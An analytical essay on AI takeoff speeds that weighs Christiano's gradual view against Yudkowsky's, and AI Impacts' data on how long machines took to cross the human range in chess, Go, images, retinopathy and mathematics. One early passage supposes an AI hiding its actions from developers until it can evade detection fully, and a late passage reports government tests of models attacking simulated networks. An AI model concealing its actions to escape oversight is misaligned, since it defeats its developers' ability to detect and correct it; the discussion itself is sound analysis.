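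Neither of the two AI trends in the collection contained a jump of ten years' progress. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. The image recognition trend had only two years of earlier results, too few to conclude much from.

### Slightly worse predecessors

Christiano's main argument in *Takeoff Speeds* is that progress should usually be smooth, because before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would already transform the world, affecting economic growth and military power nearly as much. So if AI eventually makes the economy grow by 3,000% a year, it should first make it grow by 30% a year.

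The first premise describes ordinary engineering. Most products combine many innovations, and a team that lacks one or two of them can usually still build a version that works, though less well. When many teams are competing, one of them will probably build such a version.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted this premise as true in some sense but rejected the second one. He noted that a nearly critical reactor existed an hour before the first critical one, but reactors like it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these did not fly at a fifth of its speed. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before it and a tenth of its transactions.

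The reactor is a better example than the businesses because the technology itself behaved differently on either side of a threshold. Amazon won a market in which the leader takes most of the profit, so we can't judge from its market value how well people could buy books before it existed. Yudkowsky acknowledges that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to a major technology.

He adds a threshold in an AI's behaviour. An AI that wants to act against its developers' wishes will wait if it expects to hide only 95% of what it is doing, because the developers would catch it, but will act once it is certain that it can hide everything. A small difference in ability then completely changes the AI's behaviour, and the developers learn nothing useful from the weaker system.

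#### How long before?

Even if a worse AI always comes before a better one, the gap between them may be short. Yudkowsky complains that "before" in Christiano's essay tends to mean five years, when it could just as well mean five days.

A rough calculation shows what the gap depends on. Suppose the efficiency of AI software triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and nothing else changes. A system with a fraction $q$ of a later system's efficiency then exists

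$$t = \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 3}$$

years earlier. A system 90% as efficient arrives five weeks earlier, one that is half as efficient about eight months earlier, and one that is a tenth as efficient about two years earlier. Five weeks is too short for most companies to start using a new product, let alone for the economy to change. Christiano's argument therefore works best if AI that is much worse than the final system, and not just slightly worse, is already very useful.

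### Why valuable thresholds attract effort early

Christiano expects investors to fill many of the gaps. He argues that if somebody can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum to train one that could only transform the world. The investors would earn enormous profits in the meantime.

AI Impacts used the same reasoning in its example of the faster gun, which is much more useful but also costs much more. It presented this as theory, but its later count gives some support. The researchers separated *features*, which are good to have but aren't the main point of an activity, from measures of *performance*, which are closer to that point. A ship's size is a feature, while the amount of cotton a person can clean in a day is a measure of performance.

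| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of over ten years | Jumps per trend | Large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

Some of the largest jumps were in things few customers wanted. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, a jump equal to 227 years of earlier progress in altitude records, but it carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. This pattern fits the economic argument, but six performance trends are too few to settle the question.

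The argument fails when nobody knows the threshold exists. Grace notes that by the time physicists understood that nuclear weapons were possible, a huge effort to build them was already worthwhile. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. The accepted theory of superconductors appeared to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, until researchers found a material in 1987 that superconducted above 90 kelvin.

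AI is partly like this. Companies know that more capable systems would be extremely valuable and are spending accordingly, so nobody will discover general AI by chance in a neglected field. But companies may not know which ability to fund, and this is the main reason the missing-piece view is still plausible.

### Uneven skills

The gradual view is harder to defend for systems whose skills improve at different rates, such as a self-driving car that is superb at noticing bicycles by the time it can drive everywhere. AI Impacts doubted that such systems cause large jumps, but its investigation later found a jump that closely fits this description.

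In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour. Ocean liners reached a similar average speed in about 1909, so an aeroplane that could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles, so their speed kept improving before they had the range to cross. When two pilots flew the Atlantic without stopping in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts estimates that this was about 350 years ahead of the trend.

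Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. That speed was hundreds of years ahead of the trend set by ships and aeroplanes.

For AI, the counterpart of range could be the ability to finish a job without human help. If AI does its share of a job a hundred times faster than a person, and a person does the rest at the old speed, Amdahl's law gives the speed of the whole job.

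| Share of the job AI can do | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Going from 90% to 100% makes the job eleven times faster, even though the AI works no faster than before. A defender of the gradual view can reply that the ninefold gain comes first and would already transform most industries. That seems right, so uneven skills make the last stage abrupt but not surprising. Grace similarly argues that anyone who had followed the speed of rockets separately could have predicted the jump in the case of missiles.

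AI Impacts also denies that there is one threshold at which machines become competitive with people. People differ in skill, and a machine's advantage differs from task to task, so employers could hand over work gradually. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little on some dimension that matters for almost every task.

### Many skills or one

The gradual view also depends on what intelligence is. If intelligence relied on a single principle, earlier AI systems would have little chance to be useful. The economist Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008, held that a mind's power comes mostly from a large stock of separate tools and knowledge. If so, each discovery improves a small part of the whole, and no single one turns a weak system into a superintelligence.

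Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which would already contain every component of intelligence, so nobody would have to invent each one. But Scott Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying, which makes Hanson's forecast less likely. Alexander regards Christiano as the main defender of the gradual view since Hanson.

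The psychologist Steven Pinker criticized the idea of a single scalable intelligence in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor *g*. Pinker accepts that *g* is useful for comparing people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. He likens it to a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with powerful engines may tend to have good sound systems, but nobody can learn how an engine works from the rating or build a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it.

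He adds that programs could beat people at parts of an IQ test, such as recalling strings of digits, as early as the 1970s, but that this didn't help cure cancer. He compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Some machines fly and others detect X-rays, but each uses its own technology, not a general "superpower". He uses driving to show how hard a single skill can be. The goal is simple and the rewards are huge, yet in 2022 he thought human-level driving was still years or decades away, and that progress had come from engineering aimed specifically at driving.

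Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who is told that one device, the digital computer, will play music, send messages, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. The sceptic objects that these abilities have nothing in common and that each would be very hard to achieve. The objection would have been sound advice for engineers starting on a century of work, but wrong as an argument that such a device made no sense. Aaronson thinks much of his disagreement with Pinker is about timescale.

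The computer example actually supports Hanson's view about speed. The first general-purpose computers had no music player or calendar. Programmers wrote those separately over decades, so what people could do with computers grew slowly even though the machines were fully general.

Neural networks weaken this defence, because one training run can give a network skills in many fields without anyone writing a separate program for each. Having many components slows progress only if people have to supply them one at a time. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that there are ways to "eat whole swaths of domains at once". Pinker's objection still applies where the training data don't exist. As he put it, nobody can cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures.

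### From ability to effect

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the delay comes at a later stage. In their view, better methods affect the world only after companies turn them into products and organisations change their routines, rules and training to use them. The speed of these changes depends on how quickly people and institutions adapt. Electric motors, for example, made factories much more productive only decades after their invention, when owners redesigned the factories around them.

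Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* applies this to general AI. They argue that no level of capability has special significance, that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world, and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. For this reason, they think the common comparison with nuclear weapons leads to wrong predictions.

Software development is a recent test case because programmers adopted AI early. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times faster would raise releases by 30% if coding were about 36% of the work. This estimate is rough because more activity doesn't necessarily mean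 faster work, and 180% is the top of the range.

Slow adoption limits AI's effect on the economy, but not its ability to outperform people. A chess engine can beat every human even if nobody uses it. The feedback loop also requires very little adoption, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without customers or a regulator's approval. The software figures are still relevant to that research, since it also includes work that faster coding doesn't speed up.

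Yudkowsky uses slow adoption as an argument against Christiano. He says that people can already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, and that if the law prevents people from building houses, it will prevent AI from building them too. He therefore expects useful but limited AI to have little effect on economic growth until a system can act without anyone's permission. In that case, slow adoption wouldn't slow takeoff, and it would remove the warning that Christiano expects from weaker systems.

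Christiano replies that delays will shrink gradually, because current AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI will be fast, and the systems in between should take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky's scenario also depends on an AI being able to achieve a great deal without the cooperation of existing institutions. He asserts this in the exchange more than he demonstrates it. But he has found a real tension in the gradual view. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, Christiano's weaker systems will have less time to change the world before stronger ones replace them.

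### Gradual does not mean slow

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. He defines it as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. Christiano isn't certain of even this much warning. According to Alexander, he puts the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

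Tom Davidson, who later worked with Eth on the returns to AI research, modelled a gradual takeoff in more detail. According to Alexander's summary in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would be significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, but the slopes are still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

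Measuring jumps in years of past progress can obscure this. A ten-year jump is an improvement of 34% in a trend that grows by 3% a year, but about a thousandfold in a trend that doubles every year. A fast-moving field could therefore pass the human level without ever making a ten-year jump.

### Three questions that divide the views

The four views make different predictions about three things that researchers can check.

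1. How long do machines take to go from the level of a human beginner to above the best human? On the expertise view, this crossing time should be short wherever machines have plenty of data and feedback. The missing-piece view predicts a long period of poor performance, then a quick crossing once the last component is in place. If the feedback view is right, crossing times should shrink as AI does more of the research. Hanson's picture of many separate tools suggests long crossings, though Christiano's version of the gradual view could accommodate short ones.

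2. How much general reasoning does a machine need to surpass people in a domain? The expertise view implies that it needs little in high-validity domains with good feedback. Byrnes expects general reasoning to come first and superiority in nearly every domain to follow. The feedback view needs an answer only for AI research: if that work takes general reasoning, the loop will become strong much later. Pinker would expect machines to win one domain at a time, through engineering specific to each.

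3. When developers add a component, does ability jump, does its trend become steeper, or does the old trend continue? The missing-piece view predicts at least one jump, and the feedback view predicts a steeper trend that need not begin with one. The expertise view is compatible with either, depending on whether the component was the only thing limiting the system. Defenders of the gradual view expect most new components to add one more small step to a trend that was already under way.

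## How long machines took to pass through the human range

AI has already gone from beginner level to the top of the human range in several domains, so researchers can use the dates to help answer the first of these questions. The expertise view should hold best in board games, because a program can play as many practice games as its computer allows and always learns who won. If machines took decades to cross the human range even there, either they lacked a basic component of intelligence for most of that time or the view is wrong.

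### The width of the human range

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky explained that the village idiot and Einstein are close together in "the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thought the difference between them is tiny compared with the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee. Bostrom drew the conclusion about speed in a TED talk. He expected AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a chimpanzee, and more years to reach the village idiot, but to pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are*.

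The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right of the village idiot. In his essay, Yudkowsky answers mainly with imaginary minds from science fiction, and he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His better argument is that evolution did not shape the brain for abstract work. A person needs full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This is a good reason to think minds could be far more intelligent than Einstein, but it doesn't show that Einstein and the village idiot are close together.

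AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* suggests that the human range is wide when measured by what people can do. It cites a 1957 finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Both groups included only people with enough ability to enter the field.

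Yudkowsky compares brain designs and AI Impacts compares results, so both could be right. But the speed of AI progress depends on how much work developers need to get from one level to the next, so Yudkowsky's argument works only if it takes little work to get from one design to a similar one. AI Impacts replies that breaking a random part can make a machine worse, however hard the machine was to design. Similarly, harmful mutations keep appearing in human genes, so some people will perform worse than others however hard it is to build a good brain. At the extreme, a brain-dead person often has much the same brain structure as a healthy one, yet nobody thinks that an AI performing at the brain-dead person's level would be close to the healthy person's. AI Impacts accepts that this reply also limits its own case, because it makes variation among people very weak evidence about the pace of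 AI in either direction.

Training also widens the human range. A chess beginner and a grandmaster differ largely in years of practice, whereas Yudkowsky was comparing the least and most able people. AI Impacts acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently from chess because training affects it less.

Scott Alexander once found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing, and in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) he tried to reconcile it with AI Impacts' data. One idea was that brains are specialised for tasks like swinging through trees and can play chess only in a roundabout way. He compared this to a child whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. On this theory, the worst human players are about as bad at chess as anyone could be, so a program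 enters the human range as soon as it can play at all. But he noted that self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers in 2017, even though driving uses abilities that brains are good at.

He thought the best explanation of the data was that people are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among people are large. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that improved at a steady rate from zero to 200 would then spend three quarters of the time between the village idiot and Einstein. He found this shocking, and his only physical evidence for the explanation was brain size, which he called a very weak measure. The explanation also doesn't entirely favor a slow takeoff, because it makes the leap from chimpanzees to people even larger. Once the right design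 exists, more intelligence may mostly need more inputs, as a bigger hydrogen bomb mostly needs more hydrogen.

### The recorded crossings

AI Impacts measured how long machines took to cross the human range by choosing one human performance as the bottom of the range and another as the top, then looking for the first program to reach each.

| Domain | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Dates | Years |
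|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A beginner's Elo rating, 800 | A higher rating than any human's | 1957–2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | Novices, whom the program beat easily | The world champion, who drew six games | about 1956–1994 | about 38 |
| Go | A human beginner | The top-ranked player | 1987 or earlier–2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Someone who has just learned the game | A strong professional | 1998–2018 | about 20 |
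| Image classification | Median of five untrained people, 19% error | The better of two trained people, 5.1% error | 2012–2015 | 3 |

The chess history is the most complete. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing in 1957 with a program rated 800, a figure from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. That program was probably also the first that could play a complete game, so chess programs may have spent almost no time below the human range. AI Impacts ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. The crossing took 49 years by these dates, or 40 if it ended with Deep Blue's match win in 1997, though winning a match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player overall.

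These ratings also allow a rough check on Bostrom's picture of AI as a train that speeds through the human station. From 1957 to 2006, the best programs gained about 43 points a year. From 2006 to July 2020, when the best rating was 3558, they gained about 47 a year. The early figures are doubtful, and machines' ratings come mostly from games against other machines. Still, chess programs seem to have moved through the human range slowly but without stalling, at about the same pace as they improved afterwards.

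The evidence for the other games is weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers that Arthur Samuel's program was at least as good as a beginner in 1956, partly from reports of how it impressed IBM's shareholders. At the top of the range, Chinook became champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley withdrew because of pancreatic cancer, but it never won a match against him. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the strength of 1980s programs, because those programs didn't play in rated tournaments.

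The StarCraft figure covers only part of the human range and combines two games. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, starts with programs for the original StarCraft and ends with AlphaStar, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built for StarCraft II. In 2018, AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who placed about thirteenth in that year's championship circuit. It could also give commands very quickly, and Korzekwa says the comparison with people depends on how much of this speed the rules allow. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) reports that a later version could beat 99.8% of human players, but not the very best.

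#### Why images were so quick

Machines crossed the human range in 3 years in image classification, compared with 20 to 50 years in the games, perhaps mainly because the human range in image classification is narrow. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the task is to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses from a list of 1,000 categories. People don't compete at this or make a career of it. The low end of the range comes from five people who tried the task informally, and the high end from a researcher who had practised on a few hundred pictures. A narrower range would have shortened the crossing in chess too. If the best player had been an average club player with a rating of 1500, programs improving by 43 points a year would have crossed the range from 800 in about 16 years.

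The answer also depends on which levels of performance mark the start and end of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts a program as a beginner when it makes twice as many errors as the trained person, and as superhuman when it makes half as many. Programs reached those levels four years apart, in 2013 and 2017. The same study gives 18 years for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, counting from a 1997 program that was already better than average to a 2015 program that was practically unbeatable. But another program, Polaris, had beaten a team of professionals years before 2015, so passing the best humans probably took less than 18 years.

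Games also dominate the table because their ratings and champions make their histories easy to write. AI Impacts warns that slow crossings may be less common elsewhere. Ordinary professional tasks would provide the most useful counterexamples, but few people have recorded how well beginners do them.

#### Twenty years just below the experts

Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. Researchers judge a diagnostic test by its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it identifies, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. A program that calls more cases positive will gain sensitivity but lose specificity, so judging it requires both numbers.

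Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compares programs with individual eye specialists.

| Year | Who made the diagnosis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Average of 14 specialists | 82% | 95% |
| 1996 | First program | 88% | 84% |
| 2007 | Program | 86% | 77% |
| 2013 | Program | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | Google's program | 98% | 93% |

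The first program was already almost as good as the specialists, so this history can't be used to measure how long machines took to cross the human range from beginner level. Johnson says they took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, although the dates, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart.

The results in between are relevant to the missing-piece view. Adding the two percentages gives 172 for the first program, 163 for the second, 156 for the third and 191 for Google's, against 177 for the specialists. The programs used different sets of photographs, so these totals aren't strictly comparable, and the first set may have been easy. Still, programs that were already close to the specialists made no clear progress for two decades, and then a deep neural network brought a large improvement. A machine can stay just below expert level for a long time if its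 method has reached its limit.

### When the clock starts

The argument for rapid progress concerns the time *after* a machine has the basic components. AI Impacts measures from when a program reaches beginner level, which is possible without those components. Early chess programs, for example, had search but learned nothing from their games. A proponent can therefore reply that researchers spent most of those 49 years waiting for the missing components, or for computers fast enough to make up for their absence.

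Go shows how much the measured time depends on the starting point. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which appeared in 2006, evaluates a move by playing out many possible continuations, with more playouts for moves that have done well so far. In about 2014, researchers trained deep networks to predict the moves of expert players. The table gives the time from each of these advances to May 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player.

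| Start of the clock | Date | Years to May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| First Go program | 1968 | 49 |
| Programs better than beginners | 1987 or earlier | 30 or more |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | 11 |
| Deep networks that choose moves | about 2014 | 3 |
| First win against a professional without a handicap | October 2015 | 1.6 |

Alexander made progress in Go sound even faster by ending with Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016. He wrote that programs had gone from never beating a professional to "overwhelming world champion" in six months. He also gave 1997 as a starting point, when a leading program beat an 11-year-old only with an 11-stone handicap. If Grace's dates are right, the child must have been far better than a beginner, which shows how unreliable these reference points are.

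By 2006, programs had already been in the human range for at least 19 years, so the later starting points measure how long a component took to produce superhuman play, rather than how long programs took to pass through the range. The argument depends on this wait, but choosing the components in hindsight tends to make it look short. Nobody knew in 2006 whether Monte Carlo tree search would be enough, and we now identify deep networks as decisive because superhuman play came soon after them.

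To estimate the size of this bias, suppose useful ideas arrive at random about once every ten years, all help equally, and a crossing takes 30 years. When the machine passes the best human, the latest idea will be about nine and a half years old on average. Measuring from that idea would make the crossing seem about three times as fast as it was, even though no idea was decisive.

In image classification, AlexNet, the deep network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, was the first entrant to beat the untrained people, with an error rate of 15.3%. If AlexNet also counts as the arrival of the component, both starting points give 3 years. But AlexNet was a *convolutional* network, a type that looks for the same small patterns all over an image, and a well-known earlier example, LeNet, dates from 1998. Counting from LeNet gives 17 years. AlexNet mostly added size, data and faster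 chips, so the starting date depends on whether a weak version of a component counts.

A fairer method is to choose one component and measure every domain from the same date. After AlexNet's win in 2012, deep networks took 3 years to pass a trained person at recognising images, 4 to match eye specialists, 5 to pass the best Go player and 6 to beat a strong StarCraft professional. This is reasonably good evidence for the expertise view, since one general method worked in four different domains within a few years. However, 2012 is still chosen with hindsight, and the comparison leaves out every domain where deep networks were slower or failed, because those have no end date. Machines also surpassed humans at chess, draughts and limit poker without deep learning.

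### Programs that taught themselves

People who expect fast crossings usually cite much shorter times than these, and the best known come from DeepMind's programs for board games. DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that after 36 hours it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and that it then won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. According to *Discover* magazine, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days and took 21 days to pass the stronger version that had beaten 60 top players online.

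AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese form of chess. The training works like this:

1. A neural network receives a position $s$. It returns a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction of the result, $v$, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Monte Carlo tree search explores continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that lead to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. The share of visits each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
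3. The program plays a move according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and continues, for both sides, until the game ends with a result $z$.
4. An algorithm adjusts the network's numbers, $\theta$, to reduce the error

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search gave a high one. For example, if the search gives two moves probabilities of 80% and 20% and the network gives them 20% and 80%, the second term is 1.33. It falls to 0.50 if the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term keeps the network's weights from growing too large.

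The method works because search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to imitate the search, which improves the next search, so the network keeps training on moves slightly better than its own. In Sotala's terms, the network supplies the representations and the search runs the mental simulations.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published the full results in December 2018.

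| Game | Rival program | Training time to pass it | Full training | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 12 hours | 91% of games won against Elmo |
| Go | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 30 hours | 13 days | 61% of games won against AlphaGo Zero |

The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gave AlphaZero's training time for Go as eight hours. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won with a tenth of the thinking time. The network evidently recognised which moves deserved attention, as psychologists say human experts do.

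#### Why four hours is not a crossing time

The four hours of chess training required a lot of hardware. About 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the practice games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games for chess, and about 178 years to generate those for the 13 days of Go training.

AlphaZero's four hours were the time it took to train a finished design. That design depended on tree search from 2006, deep networks, and what DeepMind had learned from two years of work on earlier Go programs. AlphaZero also wasn't the first program to surpass humans at chess, since engines had been better than the best players for more than a decade. Its training time therefore doesn't show how long research took to move machines through the human range.

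However, AlphaZero's short training time does show that once a suitable design exists, adding another domain can take almost no time. Specialised shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions when AlphaZero passed the best of them after two hours of training, with nearly the same settings it used for chess and Go. This is the strongest result for the expertise view in the history of game programs.

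It is unclear how far this result extends. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the shogi network can't play Go well. Chess and shogi are also as easy to simulate as Go, and all three games give players complete information. StarCraft hides most of the map from each player, and DeepMind couldn't simply run the same program on it. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* dates the announcement of its StarCraft project to November 2016. DeepMind already had deep networks, reinforcement learning and as much practice as it could pay for, and it took just over two years to beat a strong professional. That is fast by the standards of the earlier table, but thousands of times longer than two hours.

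### Competition mathematics

Recent progress in mathematics has been closer to that second pace. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems. AI systems reached silver-medal level in 2024 and gold in 2025. In 2026, AI companies said their systems had got full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026).

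The two years from silver to full marks cover only the top of the human range, because even a silver medallist is far better than almost everyone else at this kind of problem. The same is true of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of an ordinary champion to above the best one. AI Impacts guessed that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade. Mathematics probably took less time, about five years counting from around 2021, when language models still made frequent mistakes in primary school word problems.

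That count treats several kinds of system as one line of progress. The silver-level result in 2024 came from specialised Google DeepMind programs, one of which wrote its proofs in a formal language so that a computer could check them. In 2025 general language models reached gold with proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. A sceptic could say that language models alone went from poor to excellent even faster, or that researchers had been working on this with theorem-proving programs for decades.

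An AI that gets full marks has also only matched the best contestants, because students can get full marks too. No higher score is possible, so the contest can't show when AI passed the top of the human range, which is much higher in research mathematics.

The crossings seem to be getting shorter over time. Those that ended in 1994 and 2006 took 38 and 49 years, then Go took about 30 and Olympiad problems perhaps five. The feedback view predicts this trend, but most of these crossings ended before AI did much AI research. The list is also biased toward short recent crossings, because it leaves out slow ones that are still under way. For example, a crossing that began in 2012 can be on the list only if it took 14 years or less.

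## Which domains AI has mastered without human-level general reasoning

The fourth step of the argument is that a machine can outperform people in a domain without human-level general reasoning. To test it, we need domains closer to ordinary intellectual work than board games. In 2016 Sotala suggested that a machine could largely master mathematics and software security from existing material, but not physics. Results since then mostly support him on mathematics and partly on security, but AI has also failed at some work that needs no laboratory.

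### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a benchmark from Epoch AI with several hundred original problems by expert mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer, so a program can mark it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. Tier 4 contains the most difficult problems.

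When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

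These scores don't all come from the same set of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. But the corrections can't account for the rise. The best system in July 2025 had solved two or three problems. Even if it had also solved all 12 of the corrected problems and been marked wrong because of Epoch AI's errors, it would have scored only about 35% on the new set.

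OpenAI's role is a more serious worry, because the company funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI scored before the correction. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see (55%) than on the ones it could see (25%), though the difference may be chance. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem out of 43, so it must have solved nearly all the hidden ones too.

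Solving a problem with a known answer is different from research. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Bloom picked them for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems in a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3%).

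Mathematicians had solved none of these problems either, so the 3% result doesn't show that AI is worse than people at research mathematics. It is still far below 97.6%, even though a computer can check the work in both cases. One difference is that someone already knew how to solve each Tier 4 problem.

Companies report more impressive results on open problems when they choose the problems themselves. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that some of the first open problems AI solved were Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* suggests that people select problems with verifiable solutions, models search through a huge number of ideas, and software checks the proofs. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but it hasn't disclosed how many, so we can't tell how often the method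 works.

### Software security

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, used a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had finished. It also completed 73% of a set of shorter expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

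In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would finish 3 or fewer about a quarter of the time, and 6 or more about as often.

These results don't establish domain superiority. AISI warns that its simulated networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The 20-hour figure is also an estimate, and a person's speed on one exercise is weak evidence of what the best attackers can do. The exercise does show that a model can sometimes carry out a long piece of expert work from start to finish. Sotala's choice of security makes sense because an attempt to enter a system either works or doesn't, so much of the feedback is immediate.

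### Persuasion

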